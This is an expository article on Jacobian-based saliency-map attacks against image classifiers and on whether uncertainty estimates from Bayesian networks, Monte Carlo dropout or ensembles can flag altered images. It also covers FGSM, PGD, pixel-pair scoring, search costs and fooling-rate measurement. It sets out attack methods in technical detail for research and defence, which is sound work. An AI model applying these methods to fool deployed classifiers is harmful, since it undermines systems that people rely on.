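# Saliency-map adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the role of uncertainty estimation

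## Background: classifiers, altered images and two kinds of uncertainty

A saliency-map attack uses an image classifier's derivatives to choose a few pixels to change so that the classifier makes a mistake. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the first such attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), in 2015. These attacks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get them wrong. Some researchers have hoped that a classifier that also estimates its uncertainty would resist such inputs, or at least flag them. Most experiments on this idea have used a different type of attack, which changes every pixel slightly, so it matters which attack produced a given result.

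### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, its brightness, which researchers usually scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network passes the list through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.

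The last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, the softmax formula converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the classifier reports the first class. The formula does not guarantee that a network is right nine times in ten when it outputs 0.9, even though people read such outputs as probabilities.

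The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel brightens and everything else stays fixed. If the derivative of the logit for "7" with respect to some pixel is 3, then brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises that logit by about 0.03. This estimate holds only for small changes, because the derivative changes with the image. A network with 784 input values and ten output classes has 7,840 such derivatives, and the table of them is called its Jacobian. Software computes it with backpropagation, which is also used in training to find derivatives with respect to the weights.

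The derivatives of a network's logits and of its probabilities can differ greatly. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. When a network is very confident, its probabilities therefore hardly change in response to small changes in the pixels, even where its logits still respond strongly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports this problem with an attack objective built on softmax outputs, whose average gradient was roughly one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

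Four collections of images supply nearly all the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Input values | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | photographs | varies; 299 × 299, colour, for the Inception v3 network | 268,203 at that size | 1,000 |

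Image size matters in few-pixel attacks because ten pixels make up 1.3% of an MNIST image but only about 0.01% of an ImageNet photograph at Inception's resolution. MNIST is also unusual because its pixels are essentially "ink" or "no ink", and people can read the digits through a good deal of grey noise. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as widely accepted that many defences that work on MNIST fail elsewhere.

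### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original image, because a classifier's mistake on a heavily altered image would not be surprising. Researchers measure closeness in three main ways. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of the size of each difference. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value.

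Two alterations of an MNIST digit show how differently the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can measure the size of a change. Turning ten black pixels fully white gives an L0 distance of 10, an L2 distance of 3.2 and an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The L2 distances are about equal, but the first alteration looks like specks and the second like faint haze.

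A sparse, or few-pixel, attack has an L0 budget, which limits the number of pixels it may alter. A dense attack may change every pixel, but only by a little. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while JSMA counts each colour value separately, so changing all three values of one pixel counts as 1 under the first convention and 3 under the second.

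*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes networks' vulnerability to tiny image changes to their nearly linear behaviour. Suppose a linear score has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.1, the score rises by 7.84, easily enough to overturn a decision, even though each pixel has changed only slightly.

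The same arithmetic shows why a few-pixel attack is difficult. If the attacker can move ten pixels across their whole range, and those pixels have average weights, the score changes by at most 1.0. The attacker can no longer rely on changing many pixels and has to find ones with unusually large weights. A real network is only roughly linear, so derivatives take the place of the weights, and a map of them helps the attacker find those pixels.

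### What the attacker knows and wants

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) sort attackers by what they know in their survey *Adversarial Examples*. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the trained network, including its structure and weights, and can compute any derivative. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the label or confidence score that an ordinary user sees. Saliency-map attacks are white-box because they need derivatives.

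The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not firm, because an image that fools one network often fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, craft images that fool it, and use them against the target. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs and viewed them through a phone's image-recognition app. The app misclassified a washing machine, even though the attack had not used the app's model. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as both conservative and realistic because attacks transfer in this way.

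An attack can also be targeted, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier. The distinction may not matter much with ten well-separated classes, but it does with ImageNet's thousand, where Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Targeted attacks also vary in difficulty, because some wrong classes are much closer to a given image than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

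### The dense attacks

Five attacks often appear alongside JSMA. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the derivative of the loss J with respect to every input value, then shifts each value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes a single step, given by x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps, recomputing the derivatives each time. After every step, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

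*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that takes the same kind of step as BIM but starts from a random point inside the permitted region, and can restart from many such points. The two methods differ so little that the documentation of a widely used attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), describes BIM as PGD with an L-infinity limit and no random start.

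DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack. It makes a linear approximation of the classifier around the current image, then moves the image the shortest distance to the nearest approximated class boundary. Because the true boundary is curved, it repeats these steps until the label changes.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where x is the original image, δ is the change to it, and f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns the altered image to the target class. The attack searches for a value of the constant c that balances the size of the change against success.

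Carlini and Wagner built versions of their attack for all three distances, so the name alone is ambiguous. The L2 version spreads its changes over many pixels. The L0 version repeatedly runs the L2 attack, each time freezing pixels that contribute little at their original values, until only a small set can still be changed. It is therefore a few-pixel attack and an alternative to JSMA.

The attacks differ a good deal in how much they change an image. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's changes had an L2 size of about 20% of the image's own, compared with 100% for FGSM tuned to fool the network on 90% of images. Attacks that need little computation can still do plenty of damage. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and even a shift of 2 brightness levels out of 255 halved the accuracy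 of Inception v3.

PGD's use as the standard test has experimental support. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs. But their experiments used the L-infinity limit, so the conjecture doesn't justify assuming that a network that withstands PGD also withstands changes to ten well-chosen pixels. Researchers have since added further tests even for dense attacks. Feng and colleagues point to AutoAttack, a standard suite, and warn that a weak network can look strong if its gradients are too uninformative for PGD to follow.

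### Why softmax confidence is not enough

A fooled network can be confident in its wrong answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.25 against one MNIST network in 2014, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, offer a general account of such misplaced confidence, not specific to attacks. Training data constrain a network's function tightly in some regions of the input space and weakly in others, so many functions fit the data equally well but disagree where the constraint is weak. An ordinary network represents only one of these functions, and softmax can turn its arbitrary extrapolation into a probability near 1. Detecting this uncertainty requires comparing several of the functions.

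Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that interval, the model's predictions go wrong and its estimated uncertainty rises.

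### Splitting the total

The standard measure rests on entropy, which says how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 nats for ten.

Suppose now that several plausible models, with weights w, each predict the label y of the same image x. There are two ways to combine averaging and entropy. One can average the predictions first and take the entropy of the result, or take each model's entropy first and average those. The first number is never smaller than the second, and the gap between them is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model:

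H( mean of p(y | x, w) ) = mean of H( p(y | x, w) ) + I(y; w)

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual predictions, measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues use this decomposition. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent form that may be easier to picture, in which the epistemic term is the average divergence of each model's prediction from the mean prediction. This term is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

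Two models and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Model A | Model B | Mean prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the first row, the two models are each fairly confident but favour different classes. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the average is also 0.325. The mean prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the difference, 0.368, is disagreement. In the second row, both models predict an even split, so there is no disagreement. The mean prediction and total uncertainty are the same as in the first row, so the total alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

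The third row is the difficult case for detecting attacks. The models agree and are fairly confident, but the formula does not measure whether they are right. If an altered image pushes every plausible model towards the same wrong class, epistemic uncertainty stays low. Disagreement can therefore expose only alterations that affect the models differently.

The measures also fall short of their labels. Schweighofer and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on one best measure and that this one has been criticized. In particular, the average entropy of the models is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ambiguity in the true data-generating process. The quantity called aleatoric uncertainty is the models' estimate of that ambiguity. An attacker who alters a clear photograph of a dog may change this estimate while leaving the photograph just as clear to a person, because the estimate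 depends on the model outputs that the attacker is manipulating.

### Where the several predictions come from

The most direct source is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. In principle, one updates a prior distribution on the training data, then averages the predictions of every possible network, weighted by how probable each network is given the data. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that nobody does this exactly because there are too many weights and the function is too complicated to integrate over. Their approximation stores a mean and a spread for each weight and adjusts both during training, so the model has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. To make a prediction, the program draws a random value for every weight and runs the image through the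 resulting network. Repeating this with fresh draws gives as many predictions as needed.

The accuracy of the approximation affects how well the spread reflects real uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that Feng and colleagues call the gold standard, comes closer to the exact distribution, but it is slower and in practice limited to networks of a few hundred thousand weights.

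Monte Carlo dropout requires less computation. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting, and it is normally disabled after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and estimating uncertainty from the spread of the outputs. They proved that this corresponds to a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and it works on networks already trained with dropout.

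They rotated a handwritten 1 step by step through twelve images and ran each image through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the two images labelled 5, the outputs varied so much between passes that the probability of a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, which a single pass would not have shown.

Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty without Bayesian methods. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks separately, five by default, on the same data and average their predicted probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the training examples, but this is enough to make them disagree in useful ways. The paper also questions how Bayesian Monte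 Carlo dropout is. It argues that a dropout rate fixed by hand can hardly reflect what can be learned about the weights from the data, and that it may be more natural to see the method as an ensemble whose members share parameters.

Their recipe optionally includes training each network on FGSM examples as well as clean ones, to smooth the predictions. Such training can itself make a network harder to fool, so when an ensemble trained this way holds up under attack, the reason may be the training rather than the combination of networks.

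Averaging a network's predictions is different from using the disagreement among them. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that dropout and model averaging do little to reduce a network's vulnerability to attack. That finding concerns whether the final label is correct, and leaves open whether the spread among the predictions could help detect an attack. Even on images nobody has attacked, the spread does not always reveal that a prediction is untrustworthy. Valdenegro-Toro used Monte Carlo dropout on a network trained on MNIST digits and tested it on FashionMNIST clothing, which has no correct digit label. Some of the predictions still had low entropy.

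An ordinary network has one set of weights and gives one prediction per image, so the mean prediction in the decomposition is that prediction. The entropy of the mean therefore equals the mean of the entropy, and the mutual information is zero for every image, clean or attacked. This zero follows from the arithmetic and does not measure the network's epistemic uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty this way requires at least two models, though there are other methods, some of which examine a network's internal features. A system with a single network can still use the entropy of its softmax output to decline images with high entropy (selective prediction). However, FGSM showed in 2014 that this entropy can be low even when an attack has fooled the network.

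## How the saliency-map attack chooses which pixels to change

JSMA uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change, two at a time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues first released the attack in 2015. Their 2016 paper, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describes it and introduces the idea with a network small enough to plot.

### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues trained a small network to compute the logical function AND, which equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, passes them through a hidden layer of two units and gives one output. The correct output is the AND of the rounded inputs, so it is 1 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for (0.7, 0.3).

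The trained network outputs 0.11 for (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). Both pairs round to (1, 0), where AND is 0, so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example. Raising the second input by 0.06 (the paper prints 0.05) raises the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The network has learned nearly the right rule, but its output jumps when the second input is about 0.4, instead of at 0.5 as the rounding rule requires.

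Elsewhere, a change of 0.06 barely affects the output. Papernot and colleagues plotted the derivative of the output with respect to the second input and found a steep ridge along the boundary, with small values wherever either input was close to 0. An attacker starting from (1, 0) would therefore have to move much further than one starting from (1, 0.4). Trying a grid of values would reveal the ridge just as well for two inputs, but it is impractical for 784, where derivatives can still show which inputs matter.

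### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

An image classifier's Jacobian is a table with a row for each class and a column for each input value. *The Neural Echo* (2026), a signal-processing account of neural networks, treats this table as a local linear description of the network, meaning that close to a given image, the outputs equal the Jacobian times the image plus a constant. Each row shows how every pixel affects one class, but an attacker choosing pixels needs the columns, which show how each pixel affects every class.

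Papernot and colleagues compute the table by working forward from the input. If layer k of the network computes h_k = f(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k), where W_k holds its weights, b_k its constants and f is the non-linear function, the chain rule gives

∂h_k/∂xᵢ = f′(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k) × (W_k · ∂h_{k−1}/∂xᵢ)

Applying this layer by layer, from the pixel xᵢ to the outputs, gives what the paper calls the forward derivative. The attacker needs the weights for this but not the training data. Backpropagation gives the same numbers. The attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch runs one backward pass for each class, and each pass fills one row of the table.

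FGSM and PGD use the derivative of the loss instead. With cross-entropy loss J, correct class y, logits Z and softmax probabilities p, that derivative is

∂J/∂xᵢ = Σₖ pₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂Z_y/∂xᵢ

This weighted sum combines the ten numbers in the pixel's column into one, so it doesn't show which of the nine wrong classes would gain. FGSM uses only the sign of the sum, but an attack with a small L0 budget also needs its size to rank the pixels.

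Papernot and colleagues described forward-derivative methods as much more powerful than earlier gradient-descent methods. The Jacobian holds more information than the loss gradient, but JSMA uses only part of it, because it reduces each column to two numbers before ranking the pixels. An attacker could also rank pixels by the size of the loss derivative, so JSMA differs mainly in how it ranks them.

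### Scoring a single pixel

Saliency maps began as a way of showing people which parts of an image influence a classifier's output. Papernot and colleagues adapted them into adversarial saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much changing it should help the attacker reach a chosen target class t. The two numbers for pixel i are the derivative of the target's output and the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs:

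αᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, over all classes j other than t

The score for increasing, or brightening, a pixel is

S⁺(i) = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0; otherwise αᵢ × |βᵢ|

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target or raise the other classes taken together. Decreasing a pixel reverses every effect, so the second map reverses the conditions:

S⁻(i) = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0; otherwise |αᵢ| × βᵢ

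Multiplying α, a pixel's effect on the target class, by the size of β, its combined effect on the other classes, favours pixels that both raise the target and lower the others reasonably well. A pixel with α = 5 and β = −0.01 scores only 0.05, while one with α = 1 and β = −1 scores 1, although the first raises the target five times as fast. Papernot and colleagues describe high-scoring pixels as those that raise the target, lower the other classes significantly, or both. But because the score is a product, a pixel with a weak effect on one side can score highly only if its other effect is very large.

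The score also does not account for how far a pixel can still move. A pixel already at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so a target derivative of 5 implies a gain of at most 0.5. A black pixel with a derivative of 2 can produce a gain of 2 if the slope holds over the whole range. This matters less for MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, than for photographs with many intermediate values.

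To check the maps, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a completely black image, targeting each digit in turn. The pixels it turned white formed recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the map had evidently found pixels that matter to those digits. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own few-pixel attack, which needs fewer changes, none of the results looked like the target digit. A network can therefore classify an image as a digit even when the image contains nothing like the digit's full shape.

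### Why the attack searches for pairs

Few pixels pass both conditions alone. Papernot and colleagues therefore score two pixels together, adding their derivatives before applying the conditions:

α = α_p + α_q  and  β = β_p + β_q

For brightening, the pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, and its score is α × |β|. The paper illustrates the benefit with two pixels, called A and B here.

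| Pixels brightened | Target derivative (α) | Sum for other classes (β) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B alone | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| A and B | +4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Pixel A strongly raises the target class's output but fails on its own because it also very slightly raises the other classes' outputs. Pixel B sharply lowers the other classes' outputs but also slightly lowers the target's. Together, they raise the target's output and lower the others, giving the pair a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

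Adding the derivatives assumes that the effect of changing both pixels is the sum of their separate effects. This is true for a linear function but only approximately true for a network, and the approximation can be especially rough when the change spans a pixel's whole range. The rule also sums the derivatives over all the other classes, so a pair can pass even if it raises the output for one of them, provided that it lowers the total for the rest by more.

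Groups of three pixels would let still more combinations qualify. Papernot and colleagues mention larger groups but note that they require more computation. 784 pixels form about 80 million groups of three, some 260 times the number of pairs.

They also used the map to predict which images would be hard to attack. Their "adversarial distance" is 1 minus the share of entries in the first round's map that are above zero. In practice, they computed this share over pairs of pixels, so a value near 1 means that hardly any pair looks useful to the attacker. Averaged over many digit images, the distance broadly matched how hard it had been to change each digit into another. It measures resistance only to this attack, because an image with few qualifying pairs may still be easy to alter by some other rule.

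### The loop

The version for MNIST starts with the original image, a target class, and a list of all 784 pixels as candidates. It then repeats five steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the image as it now stands.
2. Score every pair of candidate pixels and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1 (white), or to 0 (black) in the decreasing version.
4. Remove both pixels from the list of candidates.
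5. Classify the new image, and stop if the network gives the target class.

The loop also stops when it runs out of L0 budget or candidates. Papernot and colleagues express the budget as a percentage of the image. In their main experiment it was 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds, or 112 changed pixels. They chose it because a larger budget hardly raised the success rate.

The attack recomputes the Jacobian in every round because the network is not linear. Turning two pixels white changes the inputs to the later layers, which changes the slopes for all the remaining pixels, so a pair that scored badly at the start can become the best choice five rounds later. But once a pixel reaches its limit, the attack removes it from the list of candidates and never restores its original value, even if later changes have made the alteration unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues call this "a best-first heuristic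 search without backtracking".

JSMA selects pixels one pair at a time instead of searching every possible set, because there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. It reaches 32 pixels in 16 rounds after scoring fewer than five million pairs, but it doesn't guarantee that the set it finds is the smallest possible. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which works in the other direction by ruling pixels out, doesn't guarantee this either.

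Step 3 moves each pixel all the way to white or black. With a smaller step, the pixel stays on the list until it reaches one of those values. Papernot and colleagues found that smaller steps made the attack alter more pixels, and they wanted to alter as few as possible. Turning a black pixel white far exceeds the L-infinity limit that researchers usually set for PGD.

The stopping rule affects how confident the fooled network is. JSMA stops after the first round in which the target becomes the top class, rather than continuing to raise the target's probability. The last pair of pixels it changes may move the image well past the decision boundary or only just over it. PGD can keep going after the label has changed, so it may produce much more confident mistakes. Differences in uncertainty between the two attacks therefore reflect their stopping rules as well as the number of pixels they change.

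### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use logits, but the general definition in the original paper uses the network's output probabilities. In their implementation, Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the layer before the softmax, which has one unit per digit. They explained that the softmax produces extreme derivative values that obscure how the pixels affect the units, and reported better results without it. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

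The map works differently with probabilities than with logits. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and β equals −α for every pixel. The two conditions become one, and the score becomes α². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which a program can find by sorting a single list. Logits have no fixed total, so a pixel can raise all ten at once. This is why the second condition is needed and why so many single pixels fail it. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, write the map in terms of probabilities but still describe the condition on the other classes as too strict for single pixels. That explanation fits logits, but with probabilities, every pixel that meets the condition on the target also meets the condition on the other classes.

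Using logits also has a disadvantage, because the sum β gives every class equal weight. Carlini and Wagner consider a change that would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15. If the other logits stay the same, β is positive and JSMA-Z rejects the change. Yet the rejected pixel could have been useful, because if the unlikely class's logit started at −100, it would only rise to −85, and the class's probability would still be practically zero.

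The opposite mistake is also possible: a pixel can pass both tests and still make the target less probable. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, show why with the derivative of the target's log-probability:

∂ log p_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ pₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, over all classes k other than t

Combey and colleagues weight each rival class by its current probability, whereas JSMA's β weights them all equally. In their example, an image has probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest, and the second class is the target. Lowering the first class could free as much as 0.5 of probability, while the classes at zero have none to lose.

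In an example with four classes, whose probabilities are about 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, one pixel has logit derivatives of +3, +1, 0 and −5. With the second class as target, α is 1 and β is 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 2. However, the derivative of the target's log-probability is 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99. Brightening the pixel therefore lowers the target's probability, because the first class's logit rises three times as fast as the target's. The pixel qualified only because the fourth class's logit falls, which has almost no effect on the target's probability because the fourth class's probability is already near zero. Combey and colleagues correct for this in a variant of JSMA that weights each non-target class's derivative by its probability.

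Derivatives of probabilities include this weighting automatically, but they can shrink to zero when a network is very confident. Defensive distillation, an early defence that Papernot and others proposed, made this problem extreme. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits per image was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At that scale the softmax output is so close to 0 or 1 that its derivatives round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so JSMA-F's saliency map is blank.

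On ordinary networks, later measurements only partly support the original preference for logits. With randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 56 changes per MNIST image with logits and 45 with probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they needed 58 with logits and 110 with probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu, who counted only the easiest target for each image, found that probabilities worked better on both datasets. On networks trained with distillation but without its defensive setting, brightening pixels took 52.0 changes with logits and 17.9 with probabilities on MNIST, and 42.2 and 15.5 on CIFAR-10. Logits are the safer choice when the softmax has saturated, but they do not reliably reduce the number of changed pixels.

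### The cost of searching pairs

The number of pairs among M values is M(M − 1)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of the image size. For a colour image, M is three times the number of pixels.

| Image | Input values | Jacobian entries | Pairs in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7,840 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 30,720 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet at 299 × 299 | 268,203 | about 268 million | about 36 billion |

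Later rounds have slightly fewer pairs because each round removes two candidates. Papernot and colleagues could alter an MNIST digit in less than a second. An ImageNet photograph has about 117,000 times as many pairs as an MNIST digit, and storing a four-byte score for each would take some 144 gigabytes. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per round, roughly the number of pairs if each is counted in both orders. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded it as failing on every image. Dropping the pair search would have made the attack feasible, but they found that it then succeeded far less often.

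Gao (2025), in *FastJSMA*, still describes computation as the main reason few people use the attack, and says it grows with M² × N, where N is the number of classes. The factor N applies if a program re-sums the other classes' derivatives for every pair, as the original pseudocode does. adversarial-attacks-pytorch avoids this by computing each pixel's β once, as the column total minus the target's derivative. Scoring a pair then takes the same time for a thousand classes as for ten, although filling the Jacobian still takes longer with more classes. The M² factor remains, and it is the larger obstacle for images of ImageNet's size.

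To reduce the search, Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, ranked the pixels by their effect on the target class and considered only pairs with at least one pixel from the top of that ranking. With a shortlist of the top 15% of pixels, an MNIST image has at most about 92,000 candidate pairs instead of 306,936. In a test on 10,000 MNIST images with an L0 budget of 15%, the average time per successful example fell from 0.745 to 0.473 seconds, and the share of images successfully altered fell from 82.4% to 81.6%. Shortlists of 10% and 30% took almost the same time, so scoring pairs can no longer have accounted for most of it. The search is still too large for large images, because a shortlist that is a fixed percentage of the pixels grows with the image. At 15%, an ImageNet photograph would have more than ten billion pairs to score.

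Some software avoids the search by simplifying the saliency map, so it runs a different attack under the same name. In a GitHub discussion, a user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox pointed out that its JSMA did not match the published saliency map. A maintainer replied that the paper's version is more accurate, because its extra terms check that the other logits are not rising, but that those terms might be negligible in many applications and would complicate the code. The simplified map uses only the target class's derivative, so the two highest-scoring pixels are always the best pair. This version runs much faster than the original algorithm, but it can pick pixels that the original would reject for raising other classes' scores.

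## How fooling rates are measured

The term "fooling rate" comes from work on a dense attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of small changes that would fool a network when added to almost any photograph. They built the pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing no value by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255. They then added it to the 50,000 validation images and reported the share whose predicted label changed, which was 93.3% for a network called CaffeNet. Their formula is

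fooling rate = (1/m) Σ 1[k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ)]

where m is the number of images, v is the pattern and k(x) is the network's label for image x. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The true label does not appear. An image that moves from one wrong label to another therefore counts as fooled, and so does one that the network got wrong at first and gets right after the attack.

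Some researchers calculate the fooling rate using only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that papers differ on this, so a fooling rate is hard to interpret unless its source specifies which images it covers.

### One attack, several percentages

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack causes it to misclassify 760 of those 950 and changes its predicted label for 20 of the other 50.

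| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label-change rate | (760 + 20) / 1,000 | 78% |
| Success on correctly classified images | 760 / 950 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | (950 − 760) / 1,000 | 19% |

Robust accuracy is the accuracy on clean images times the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack, here 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 81%, which overstates the attack's success rate because it counts 50 images that the network got wrong without any attack. The overstatement grows as clean accuracy falls. With a clean accuracy of 60% and the same robust accuracy, the subtraction still gives 81%, but the attack has succeeded on only 68% of the images that the network originally classified correctly.

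*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of few-pixel attacks, defines robust accuracy as the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Accuracy measured only on the attacked images can be slightly higher, because an attack can move a misclassified image into its true class. If 5 of the 20 relabelled images landed on their true class, that accuracy would be 19.5%.

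Targeted attacks need a different denominator. Papernot and colleagues define JSMA's success rate as the share of attempts that end in the chosen target class. They paired each digit image with all nine wrong classes, so 10,000 images gave 90,000 attempts. In the example, the 950 correctly classified images would give 8,550 attempts. If 4,275 of these reached their target, the success rate would be 50%, even if 760 of the images, or 80%, were misclassified as at least one of their target classes.

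None of these rates measures a loss of confidence. Papernot and colleagues list confidence reduction as an attacker's goal in its own right, but an attack that lowers the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 still counts as a failure. That drop could be enough to make a classifier with an uncertainty threshold decline to classify the image.

Networks that make random draws, such as those using Monte Carlo dropout, can also give the same image different labels on different runs. To calculate robust accuracy, Feng and colleagues therefore average the probabilities from 100 draws and take the top class as the network's prediction.

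### When the classifier may decline to answer

A classifier can also reject images whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If it rejects 600 of the 760 successfully altered images, 160 get through, and the attack's success rate on the 950 correctly classified images falls from 80% to 16.8% (160/950). *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) instead calculates the attack's success rate over all images, then multiplies it by the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. In this example, the result is 76% × 160/760, or 16.0%.

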